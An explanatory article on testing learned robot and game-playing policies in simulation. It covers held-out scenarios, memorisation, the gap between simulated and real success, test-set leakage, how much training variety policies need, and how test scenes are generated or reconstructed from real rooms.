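# Testing learned policies on held-out simulated scenarios, and when the simulator misleads

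## What a simulated test can show about a learned policy

A policy is the rule by which a robot, a vehicle or a software agent chooses its next action from what it observes. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, but a learned policy comes from a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the resulting actions earn a high score or resemble those of a human demonstrator. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the policy will behave somewhere new, so developers have to test it. Trials on physical machines are slow and expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies of robot policies report success rates from a small number of them, perhaps 20 to 40. Developers therefore do much of their testing in a simulator, a program that computes what the policy would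 observe and what would follow from each of its actions.

An invented example will help define the terms. A company sells a robot arm that puts household objects in a box, and claims that the arm succeeds at least 90% of the time in kitchens that weren't used in its training. A reviewer has a copy of the arm's policy, a kitchen simulator and plenty of computer time.

A *scenario* is one fully specified test situation, such as a particular worktop with the mug's handle to the left, the lamp on, the box in a set position and the arm folded at the start. An *episode* is one run of the policy in one scenario, and it ends in a score or, for the invented arm, in success or failure. The test is *closed-loop*, meaning that the policy's actions change what it sees next. If the arm knocks the mug over, the next image shows the mug on its side. In an *open-loop* test, such as one on recorded video,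 the mug would stay upright whatever the arm did.

The *scenario distribution* is the set of situations that a claim covers, together with how often each occurs. The invented company didn't specify one. Suppose its arm succeeds with 99% of mugs and 50% of cutlery. Then the 90% claim is true only if cutlery makes up no more than about 18% of the objects. So before running any tests, the reviewer has to ask whose kitchens the company means and what objects are in them.

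Finally, a *held-out scenario* is one that the developers used neither to train the policy nor to choose between versions of it. People forget the second condition more easily. If the company trains twenty versions and ships the one that does best in the test kitchens, those kitchens are no longer held out, even though no version trained in them.

### Scoring well from memory

Held-out scenarios are needed because policies that follow different rules can get the same training score. Suppose the invented arm trained in fifty simulated kitchens and, in each kitchen, the mug always stood within a few centimetres of the same spot. Two different rules would get a perfect training score. One locates the mug in the camera image and steers the gripper towards it. The other recognises the kitchen from its background and replays the motion that worked there before. The reviewer cannot tell from the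 training score which rule the arm learned.

Simulators make it easy for a policy to memorize its training scenarios and replay what worked. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) explain in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that a simulator is a finite, unchanging program whose only source of noise is the random seed, the number that starts its random-number generator and so determines details such as the initial layout. A learner that trains long enough on a few seeds will exhaust the variation they contain. In very simple tasks, a small number of training seeds was enough to prevent this problem. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, good performance with about ten training seeds carried over to 100 unseen ones. But in a throwing task with five goal boxes, only one of which counted, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 100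 training seeds. The amount of variety needed depends on the task, and the only way to find out is to test on seeds not used in training.

For a long time, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, trained and scored their policies in the same game, so they had little occasion to notice whether a policy would work elsewhere. An early workshop paper, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticised results that came from very few environments and from ad hoc tuning. In 2011 the same group, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, developed the argument in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. Their example was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A designer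 could submit an "algorithm" that simply contains the best policy for that valley, and it would outscore every competitor that actually learns. They used the term *evaluation overfitting* for good performance in an evaluation without good performance in the target distribution, the range of conditions that the evaluation stands for. They did not object to specialising to the target distribution, only to specialising to the test at the target's expense.

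Whiteson and colleagues argued that a simulator's unlimited supply of fresh data makes overfitting to the test more likely, because the designer can keep trying settings until nothing about the coming test is uncertain. They proposed drawing new environments from a distribution for every evaluation. Where that distribution is only a guess at the target, they proposed keeping it secret from the designers, which requires a trusted third party. This is feasible in a competition but hard to keep up over years of published comparisons.

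In 2018 several groups measured how much learned policies overfit to their training scenarios. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) noted that Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good fixed sequence of actions and plays it without using the screen as input, had once beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. They then trained agents in mazes to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones. In each training maze they flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, then kept the flips fixed. When the probability of a flip was one half, there was no general rule to learn, so agents could succeed in training only by memorising. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still came close to the maximum reward. Common precautions, such as random starting positions or randomly repeated actions,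 did not reliably prevent or even reveal the memorising.

Other results from that year support the same conclusion. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Torrado and colleagues trained policies on a single level of a Zelda-like game. The policies scored near the maximum on that level, but on other levels they often scored below a policy that acts at random. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built a platform game with a practically endless supply of levels. Agents trained on 100 levels solved about 99% of episodes on those levels and 67% on new ones. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced a successor suite of games called Procgen, similarly warns that training on a fixed sequence of levels gives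 "an illusion of meaningful progress".

The same pattern has since appeared with robot arms. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks for policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks keep the instruction, objects, surroundings and success criterion of the training tasks, and shift only the starting positions, by amounts too small to see. When they moved the objects further, policies that had scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to nearly zero. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing the arm was supposed to fetch, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with gibberish, the arm still fetched the salad dressing.

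This collapse is good evidence against general skill, and finding it required no physical robot. The policies had done well in the same simulator with the objects in their usual places, so a defect in the simulated physics or rendering is unlikely to explain it. A simulated test can refute a claim of general skill in this way much more easily than it can establish one.

An average score also depends on which scenarios it includes. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that the policy OpenVLA has a total score of 0.52 on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. The total also includes tests with recoloured objects and reworded instructions, where a policy that replays its training motions still does well. Newer policies are less brittle, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across seven kinds of change in a related suite, but 58.4% when the layout of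 the objects changes.

### Performance as an average over scenarios

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supply a compact way of writing all this down. They treat a test as a family of environments indexed by a *context* $c$. The context does the work of a seed, a level number or a list of parameters. It settles how the environment starts and responds, what the policy observes and what earns reward, and it stays fixed within an episode. For present purposes a context is a scenario. If $p(c)$ is the probability of each context and $R(\pi, c)$ the expected score of policy $\pi$ in it, then the policy's performance is

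$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[R(\pi, c)\big].$$

A policy's average performance is the mean result of running it in scenarios sampled in proportion to how often they occur. If each episode can only succeed or fail, this average is the success rate.

A policy's training score is its average performance on the training contexts, and its test score is its average performance on held-out contexts. The *generalisation gap* is the training score minus the test score. The gap is useful for diagnosis but is a poor measure of a policy's overall quality. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. They add that in supervised learning, an easier test set can hide a real weakness. They recommend reporting test performance first, with the gap beside it.

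The framework can also include the real world by treating simulated and real situations as parts of one large family, with training on the simulated part and deployment in the real part. The *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the matching real situations, is then another difference between two averages.

### Three errors between the score and the kitchen

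The reviewer of the invented arm wants to know one average and has measured another. Let $D$ be the deployment distribution, the kitchens of actual buyers, and let $T$ be the test distribution, from which she draws her simulated kitchens. Write $R_{\text{real}}(D)$ for the arm's true success rate in buyers' kitchens, $R_{\text{sim}}(D)$ for its rate in faithful simulated counterparts of those same kitchens, $R_{\text{sim}}(T)$ for its rate over the whole test distribution, and $\hat{R}_n$ for the score she measured on $n$ scenarios. Add and subtract the two middle quantities, and

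$$R_{\text{real}}(D) - \hat{R}_n = \underbrace{R_{\text{real}}(D) - R_{\text{sim}}(D)}_{\text{simulator error}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{sim}}(D) - R_{\text{sim}}(T)}_{\text{scenario error}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{sim}}(T) - \hat{R}_n}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

A negative error means that the test overestimated the arm's performance. *Simulator error* is the difference in performance between the simulator and the real world on the same kitchens, and comes from flaws such as wrong friction or unrealistic images. *Scenario error* is the difference in performance between two sets of kitchens in the same simulator. *Sampling error* is the chance variation that comes from testing on a limited sample.

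The identity holds for any simulator because the middle quantities cancel. But $R_{\text{sim}}(D)$ exists only if every real kitchen has a simulated counterpart. Badithela and colleagues write this pairing as a function that maps each real environment to a simulated one. If the simulator has no wet lettuce, someone has to decide what to use instead, and the effects of that choice become part of the simulator error.

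Memorising causes scenario error. When the test kitchens are near-copies of the training kitchens, a policy that plays back what it memorised has a high $R_{\text{sim}}(T)$ but a low $R_{\text{sim}}(D)$. Choosing between versions on the test scenarios biases the sampling error instead. For a fixed policy and fresh random scenarios, that error averages zero over repeated tests. But if the company used the same scenarios to pick the best of twenty versions, the measured score will tend to be too high.

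The same add-and-subtract step has a precedent in image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. They split the change in a classifier's score into parts due to tuning on the old test set, a shift in the distribution, and random sampling. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, while sampling 10,000 new images could account for only about one point either way. They attributed most of the drop to the shift in distribution, because the classifiers kept nearly the same ranking, and the later ones, which had the most opportunity for tuning on the old set, lost less than the earlier ones. A reviewer of kitchen robots should probably expect a larger drop, since this study used no simulator and tried to reproduce the original distribution.

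Suppose, using invented numbers, that the arm's true success rate is 78% in buyers' kitchens, 85% in simulated versions of those kitchens, and 91% over the test distribution. The reviewer sees only the measured score, and she repeats the test with larger and larger samples.

| Test scenarios | Measured score | Simulator error | Scenario error | Sampling error | Real rate minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
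| 100 | 94.0% | −7 | −6 | −3.0 | −16.0 |
| 1,000 | 90.4% | −7 | −6 | +0.6 | −12.4 |
| 10,000 | 91.2% | −7 | −6 | −0.2 | −13.2 |

The typical size of the sampling error is $\sqrt{0.91 \times 0.09 / n}$, which is 2.9 percentage points for 100 independent scenarios, 0.9 for 1,000 and 0.3 for 10,000. The other two errors do not depend on $n$, so the total error approaches −13 percentage points as $n$ grows.

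After 10,000 scenarios, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 90.6% to 91.8%, entirely above the company's 90%. Yet the arm fails in more than one in five buyers' kitchens. The interval is statistically sound, but it describes $R_{\text{sim}}(T)$, and buyers care about how the arm performs in their kitchens.

Errors of opposite sign can also cancel, which is harder to catch. If the invented simulator made objects more slippery than real ones, the simulator error might be +7 instead of −7. With a scenario error of −6, the simulated score would then be within about a point of the true score, and correcting the friction would make the agreement worse.

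More computer time shrinks only the sampling error. To estimate the scenario error, the reviewer needs facts about buyers' kitchens, and to estimate the simulator error, she needs real trials matched with simulated ones. If she rebuilds some of the company's test kitchens and runs the real trials there, she learns $R_{\text{real}}(T) - R_{\text{sim}}(T)$, the simulator error on the test distribution. This equals the simulator error in the identity only if the simulator is wrong by the same amount in the test kitchens and in buyers' kitchens. A simulator that is off by two points on dry mugs in a tidy room may well be off by seven on wet mugs by the sink.

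## Separating training scenarios from test scenarios

No test could contradict the invented company's 90% claim as it stands, because the claim leaves open which kitchens count, what success is and whether the 90% is an average. Suppose the reviewer and the company settle on this wording, also invented:

> The arm puts the requested object in the box within 60 seconds, without dropping or damaging anything, in at least 90% of episodes. The episodes take place in buyers' kitchens, none of which contributed to the arm's training. The objects come from 40 listed categories, in the proportions in which people leave them on worktops.

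The new wording specifies a population of scenarios, a score and a threshold. A looser score could give a much higher number from the same runs. *ArtManip* (2026) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to open and close knives, lighters, staplers and tongs, then tested it on five lighters not used in training, with 100 runs from each starting grip. The hand succeeded at least once with every lighter, which gives a score of 100%. On average, 92.8% of the grips on a lighter worked at least once. Of all the individual runs, 72.1% succeeded. The paper reports all three figures, but only the last describes how often a buyer could expect an ordinary attempt to succeed.

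The threshold needs the same care. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that a real robot unplugged a charger in 90.0% of trials across eight unseen environments, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points between environments. Since no environment can exceed 100%, a spread that large means the success rate in at least one was below 80%, though with only five trials in each, some of the spread is luck. The invented claim is about an average over buyers, so it allows a few kitchens in which the arm usually fails, which a buyer might not expect.

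### What each kind of split can support

The easiest way to hold scenarios back is to reserve random seeds. CoinRun, a platform game built by Cobbe and colleagues, generates each level from one of about four billion seeds, so the same seed will rarely appear in both training and testing. Because both sets of levels come from the same distribution, any gap between the two scores, apart from chance, measures how much the policy depends on the particular levels it trained on. Good results support claims only about scenarios from the same generator. For example, if a kitchen generator never puts a wet plate on the worktop, testing on new seeds won't show whether the policy can handle one.

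A tester can also recombine factors that appeared separately in training. Suppose the invented arm trained on mugs in bright kitchens and forks in dim ones. A fork in a bright kitchen combines familiar factors, but a policy that chose its grip partly by image brightness would fail there. Success would support the claim that lighting doesn't interfere with grasping, at least for the combinations tested. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* cautions against relying on tests that change one factor at a time, for instance with special lamps or 3D-printed objects of different sizes, because real scenes vary in many ways at once. The study instead held out whole environments and whole objects, and tested new objects in a familiar room, a familiar object in new rooms, and new objects in new rooms.

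Test scenarios are usually harder when they go beyond the range of values used in training. For knives, *ArtManip* compares the percentage of successful runs on one object from training, unseen knives within the training range, knives with joint damping outside that range, and knives with larger or smaller parts than any in training.

| Knives in training | Knife from training | Unseen, within range | Damping outside range | Dimensions outside range |
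|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 29.4 | 20.7 | 30.8 |
| 5 | 87.0 | 64.6 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| 10 | 88.8 | 70.5 | 59.6 | 35.7 |
| 30 | 93.9 | 85.0 | 74.9 | 55.5 |

The policy trained on thirty knives scores between 56% and 94%, depending on the split. Increasing the number of training knives from one to ten more than doubled success on unseen knives within the training range, but added only five points on knives of unfamiliar dimensions. A test outside the training range supports a claim about the values it includes, but is weak evidence about values further out.

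Testing with new *assets*, the 3D models, textures and room plans from which a simulator assembles its scenes, supports claims about how a policy handles unfamiliar things, but unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) gave an existing robot policy further training at picking up objects in simulated homes, then tested it on six kinds of object absent from that training. With one method, success on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, mainly once the training set included soap dispensers and salt shakers, which have a similar shape. A single score for all unseen objects can hide a decline on one kind. The method with the best average succeeded with only 12% of wine bottles, well below the policy's rate before the extra training.

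Sometimes a new asset changes what the task requires. Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing*, studied a competition that gave entrants two levels of each game and tested them on three hidden ones. Even the best entries did no better on the hidden levels than an agent acting at random. In one of the games, Missile Command, the first two levels contain only red missiles, while later levels add faster blue ones. A policy may fail against the blue missiles because it never had the chance to learn that missiles come in different speeds, not because it memorised the first two levels.

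The broadest claims about a policy require test scenarios from a source not used in training. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* reported an early test of this kind in 2018. The researchers trained policies on generated levels of four games, then tested them on new generated levels and on five human-designed levels. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the better policy won 57% of generated levels at the highest difficulty and none of the human-designed ones. The researchers had judged the two sets comparable in difficulty, so the gap probably came from how the generator arranged its levels. In Solarfox, a game of collecting gems, a policy scored about as well on the human-designed levels as on the generated ones, but this result came from a single training run.

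Reserved seeds would not have revealed the problem in Frogs. Independent test scenes for the kitchen arm could come from scans of real kitchens, or be built by someone who has never worked with the company's generator.

### How test scenarios leak into training

Test scenarios can overlap with training scenarios even when the two sets are generated from different seeds. Suppose the company generates 2,000 training kitchens and 500 test kitchens this way, but builds all of them from the same five room plans and twelve worktop textures. A policy that learns where the worktop edge lies in each of the five plans will do well on both sets, but may still fail in a kitchen with a sixth plan. To prevent this overlap, the company has to divide its library of plans, textures and object models first, then generate the training kitchens from one part and the test kitchens from the other.

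Different seeds can also produce the same scene. If a generator has $N$ equally likely layouts and the policy trains on $k$ random seeds, the chance that a fresh test seed repeats a layout from training is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^k.$$

With 1,000 layouts and 2,000 training seeds, about 86% of the "held-out" test scenarios would repeat a layout from training. Real generators usually vary some details continuously, so exact copies are rare, but moving a mug two millimetres does not create a meaningfully new scenario. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in LIBERO, whose test tasks have starting positions that differ from those in training by amounts too small to see. Checking for near-copies requires a measure of similarity, such as the distance between object positions, and a rule for what counts as too close. Duplicates within the test set cause a different problem, because they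 count one situation several times. *ArtManip* removed near-identical starting grips before its evaluation.

"Unseen" is even harder to define for policies built on large pretrained models. *π0.5* (2025) describes a household robot policy of the same name, trained on robot data together with captioned images and other material from the web. When the developers left out the web material, the policy became significantly worse with categories of object that were missing from the robot data. They suspect that the policy had learned about those objects from the web data. Such learning is legitimate and benefits buyers, but it means that an object missing from the robot data may still have appeared in the model's other training data. A tester who wants to know how the arm copes with a truly unfamiliar object therefore can't rely on the list of objects in the robot data. Korniak and colleagues started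 from π0.5 and measured success relative to the unmodified policy, which at least separates the effect of the extra training from the model's existing abilities.

Choosing between versions on the test set is also a leak, and it can lift a failing arm's score past 90%. Suppose each of the company's twenty versions has a true success rate of 85% over the test distribution and is tested on its own sample of 100 kitchens. The best score will average about 91%, and the chance that at least one version reaches 90% is nearly nine in ten. With 1,000 kitchens per version, the best score still averages about 87%. If all twenty are tested on the same kitchens, they will tend to fail in the same ones, and the best score will be less inflated. In each case, retesting the chosen version on a fresh sample brings its expected score back to 85%.

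Reusing a test set doesn't always do much damage. Recht and colleagues found that years of reuse explained little of the drop in accuracy they measured. But a company under pressure to reach 90% has a strong incentive to keep trying, so the reviewer shouldn't assume that reuse will do as little harm here. She can ask for one set of kitchens for comparing versions and another that stays closed until the company has chosen a version. If the arm fails on the closed set and the company changes the arm in response, that set becomes a development set, and the next version needs a new closed set. The π0.5 evaluation similarly used mock homes for comparisons and three real homes for a final evaluation.

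### How many training scenarios a policy needs

The number of scenarios a policy needs in training depends on how varied the task is and how the policy learns, while the number needed to test it depends on how precise the measured score has to be. Training on more scenarios doesn't by itself narrow the score's confidence interval. Cobbe and colleagues measured every score over 10,000 episodes, whether the policy had trained on 100 levels or 16,000. Robot studies often train on more scenarios than they test on. *RoboPocket* (2026), which describes a phone-based system for collecting robot demonstrations, reports an experiment that trained on data from 32 environments and 47 pairs of objects and tested in three scenes. The 85.0% in the knife table comes from 5,400 runs but only five unseen knives.

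Researchers first used games to measure systematically how performance depends on the number of training scenarios. Cobbe and colleagues trained a three-layer network and a deeper one on different numbers of CoinRun levels. They also trained the deeper network, with added memory, in randomly generated mazes. Each cell gives the percentage of levels solved in training, then in testing.

| Training levels | CoinRun, three-layer network | CoinRun, deeper network | Mazes |
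|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | – |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

With 100 training levels, the two networks did equally poorly on new levels, but with 4,000 the deeper network was 17 points ahead. So the number of training levels CoinRun requires isn't fixed. At 16,000 levels, the three-layer network had almost no generalisation gap but still failed one new level in eight. In the mazes, the gap disappeared only at around 128,000 levels.

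*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen, training policies for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Policies needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the training score also rose once the set passed a certain size, even though a larger set gives a policy more to learn. The researchers attribute this to the easy levels in a varied set, which teach skills that help with the hard ones.

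The researchers also tested training without that variety. They trained policies on one fixed sequence of levels, where a policy advanced after each success and returned to the start after a failure. Most policies became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random sequences, performance collapsed, and the policies had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

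Simpler tasks need fewer levels. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, found that about 1,000 were enough in four tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and obstacles, while two Procgen games needed more than 10,000. They attribute the difference to Procgen's greater variety. That is plausible, but the MiniGrid policies also received coded descriptions of nearby cells instead of images and were trained by a different method.

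### Training variety for robots

Developers can't collect demonstrations in 10,000 real kitchens, and recent work suggests that they may not have to. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, policies trained in 32 environments, each with its own object, succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials on four tasks. These were real trials in eight unseen environments, with two unseen objects in each. Beyond roughly 50 demonstrations per environment, more demonstrations added little. With $S$ for the score (out of 1) in new situations and $X$ for the number of training environments or objects, the results roughly followed a power law,

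$$1 - S = \beta X^{-a},$$

where $\beta$ and $a$ are positive constants fitted to each task.

Under power laws of this kind, performance keeps improving, but each equal gain takes more new environments or objects than the last. For placing a computer mouse on its pad, the group predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of environment and object. The policy scored 0.933 with 32 pairs, so halving the remaining shortfall from a perfect score would take nearly four times as many. The group did not test this prediction. Each fit rests on six data points, and the formula assumes that the shortfall can shrink to zero. But some failures may come from the gripper or the camera and persist however many rooms the policy trains in.

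Pretraining probably explains much of the difference between 32 rooms and 10,000 game levels. When the same group trained the image-processing part of the network from scratch, the score on a pouring task fell from 0.90 to 0.03. With pretraining, that part had already learned from a large collection of images, so the policy only had to learn what to do from the robot data.

*π0.5* reports a similar result. It compares versions of a policy trained on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct data samples each time, so that only the variety changed. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. For comparison, the paper includes a version trained on data from the test homes themselves, a deliberate leak. It did about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations, which suggests that little of a generalisation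 gap remained for those tasks. But a version trained on the same 104 locations without the data from other robots and the web did significantly worse, so the number of training homes means little unless the developer also says what else the policy learned from.

Varied training scenarios help most when the test scenarios differ in similar ways. Korniak and colleagues varied scenes and objects separately in simulation. Training on one object in up to 16 scenes improved success in new scenes, but hardly raised it above the starting policy on new objects. Training on more objects, with one scene each, improved both. They suggest that a new object may need a new way of grasping, while a new scene mostly just looks different. In tests on real robots, *SimFoundry* (2026) found that adding one, three or nine variants of each object to simulated training tended to improve success with both the original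 objects and unseen ones, though its results pool only 25 trials.

Policies improve more slowly on other kinds of novelty as training environments are added. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 raised success under altered camera viewpoints only from 0.27 to 0.43. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats adapting to new surroundings and moving precisely as largely independent goals, so training in more kitchens may not help a robot arm that keeps missing a narrow slot.

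Language models show a similar pattern. *RLVE* (2025) trained them on automatically checked reasoning problems from generators that can each produce unlimited data. Training on more generators improved results on 50 held-out generators, but more data alone was not enough to improve general reasoning. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trained models to use software tools, found a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85 and suggests that the later environments overlapped with the earlier ones. Some of the difference in gains may also be because the second step added only 10 environments, while the first added 25.

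If the invented company tells the reviewer that its arm trained in fifty kitchens, she should ask how many differently shaped objects it picked up there. If it picked up the same mug in every kitchen, she has some reason to expect it to succeed with that mug in a new kitchen, but very little reason to expect it to succeed with a ladle.

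## Building the scenario set

The reviewer needs simulated kitchens to test the hypothetical robot arm in. She can write rules that generate them, fill in templates, replay recordings, work from lists of known hazards, or reconstruct real rooms. Each method leaves out different situations, so she will probably need more than one.

### Rules, templates, recordings and catalogues

*Procedural generation* requires a library of assets and a set of rules, but once these are set up it takes the least effort of any method, because additional scenarios need only computer time. A programmer might specify that a kitchen has one worktop, one lamp and two to eight objects, and a program fills in the rest with random numbers. CoinRun and the Procgen games make their levels this way. The method produces combinations that nobody would have thought to write down, but only of things the programmer included,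 and at frequencies the programmer chose. If the program picks the number of objects evenly between two and eight, a worktop with eight objects will be as common as one with three. That is unlikely to be true of buyers' kitchens, and generating more kitchens won't correct it.

A *parameterised template* starts from a type of event instead. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels for describing driving scenarios. A *functional* scenario describes the event in words, a *logical* scenario expresses it as ranges of numbers, and a *concrete* scenario, the only kind a simulator can run, has one number from each range.

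| Level | Driving example from Menzel and colleagues | Invented kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve | A mug stands beside a full draining rack |
| Logical | Ranges for lane width, curve radius and both positions, with the truck ahead of the car | Gap to rack 1–15 cm, mug width 6–11 cm, handle at any angle |
| Concrete | One value for each of these | Gap 4 cm, width 8 cm, handle at 210° |

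The levels exist because safety experts discuss hazards in ordinary language, while a simulator needs exact values. The logical level can also include conditions and correlations, such as how lane width varies with curve radius, so that the template doesn't produce roads that nobody would build. A probability distribution over each range is optional. Without one, a tester can check that the policy copes across the ranges, but has no basis for saying how often it will succeed in use.

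Templates cover variations on known events thoroughly but miss events for which nobody wrote a template. They can also leave open what happens after the scenario starts. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that specify attributes, such as another car's starting speed, from those that specify trajectories. Only a specified trajectory fixes the other car's later movements in advance. In a closed-loop test, a trajectory that made sense for one policy may make no sense for another.

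Cars in a replayed recording don't react to what the policy does. Suppose the recorded driver kept going at a junction. If the policy brakes there instead, the recorded car behind will continue along its old path and hit the policy's car. The tester can replace the recording with a model of how other drivers react, but then the result depends on that model. Replaying a starting layout works better for the kitchen arm, because mugs don't move until the arm touches them. The same problem would arise if a person were reaching across the worktop, because a recorded person wouldn't react to the arm.

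Recorded events really happened, and recordings can also feed the templates. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes a procedure in which engineers record a motorway test drive, find concrete scenarios in the data, and assign each one to an existing logical scenario or write a new one for it. They can then vary the recorded values. With enough driving, the recordings also show which values are common. They still miss whatever didn't happen while the cameras were running, and the sample may be unrepresentative, for example because households that agree to let a company film their kitchens may tidy up first.

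Experts can add hazards that are too rare to record. Menzel and colleagues describe a hazard analysis in which specialists rate each hazardous scenario by how often people encounter the situation, how severe the harm could be and whether anyone could still control the outcome. One project they cite, on an unmanned vehicle that protects motorway roadworks, examined every combination of scenario elements and possible malfunctions. This is feasible when the vehicle has a narrow job. Regulations are another source of scenarios. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* mentions logical scenarios, taken from a UN regulation, for a lane-keeping system.

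Accident records supply details that an expert might not imagine, but they mostly describe human mistakes, and learned policies make different ones. Zhou and colleagues exposed memorisation in LIBERO by testing whether an arm reaches for a bottle that isn't there, a test no one would have derived from records of kitchen accidents. Accident records also rarely show how often the same situation ended well, so a catalogue built from them is a good list of things to test but a poor basis for a success rate. The same is true of scenarios that a search algorithm chooses because the policy fails in them.

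### Reconstructing real scenes

Building by hand a convincing simulated copy of a real kitchen, called a *digital twin*, takes a long time. Two systems from 2026 automate most of the work, and both then produce *digital cousins*, which are altered scenes that keep what matters for the task.

*SimFoundry*, which appeared earlier as a source of training data, starts from a video of a tabletop. A depth-estimation model converts one frame into a cloud of points in space, and a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, identifies the objects. The system cuts the objects out of the picture one at a time, filling in the background behind each before cutting out the next. Another model generates a complete 3D shape from each cut-out, including the back, which is not visible in the video. The system then fits the shape to the point cloud to find the object's size and position. For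 a drawer or a hinged lid, a vision-language model proposes the joints, a second one grades a video of the simulated movement, and the first revises its proposal until the grade is high enough.

The vision-language model also supplies each object's mass and friction, but these values are guesses from appearance, not measurements. Finally, a physics engine runs until everything settles, which makes the scene stable but may shift objects from their real positions. Reconstruction takes about five minutes per object, and operators spent a few more minutes adjusting the scenes for the robot experiments. The procedure assumes a single flat surface, so the invented reviewer could use it for a worktop but not for a sink full of dishes.

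To make an object cousin, SimFoundry uses a vision-language model to divide an object into parts, such as a mug's handle and body, and propose changes to one part's geometry, structure or appearance. An image model draws the altered object, the vision-language model filters out implausible results, and SimFoundry turns each accepted image into a new 3D shape. Scene cousins rearrange objects according to relations such as "left of" or "on top of" and can add clutter. Task cousins keep the scene but set a new goal, such as putting the tennis ball in the bowl instead of the marker in the cup.

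*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 360-degree panorama of a room. A generative model turns it into two versions of the scene, one that produces realistic images from any viewpoint and one that is a mesh of solid surfaces for the physics. The mesh is bumpy, so the system finds the largest flat work surface and smooths it until its height varies locally by no more than a centimetre. Printed markers on the table align the real camera and robot with the simulated ones. The system reconstructs rigid objects from images, but for objects that bend or have joints it takes the closest-looking item from a library, because reconstruction often fails to give them working joints or realistic softness.

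For scene cousins, a language model writes an instruction to change the room's layout, style, textures or lighting. One automatic check then discards any room without a usable work surface. Another compares views of the new room with matching views of the original and repeats the edit if they look too similar. This helps prevent near-copies like those that spoiled LIBERO, but two cousins could still be near-copies of each other because each is compared only with the original. The instructions also forbid any change to the table's position, height, orientation or size, so the invented reviewer could not use these scene cousins to test whether the arm copes with a higher worktop. Object cousins are other items of the same category from the library, with different shapes, materials and physical properties.

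### How well reconstructed scenes agree with real trials

SimFoundry compares simulated and real success rates on seven tasks. It tests five general-purpose robot policies on four simpler tasks without further training, and three of those policies on three harder tasks after further training on 50 real demonstrations per task. Each policy ran 25 times per task in simulation and 25 times in the real world. The averages below come from the paper's published rates.

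| Task | Policies | Average real success | Average simulated success | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put marker in cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 0.995 |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 25% | 30% | 0.960 |
| Put cup in bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 0.907 |
| Clear table | 5 | 13% | 21% | 0.810 |
| Store marker in drawer | 3 | 47% | 8% | 0.915 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0.910 |
| Stack dishware | 3 | 80% | 33% | 0.883 |

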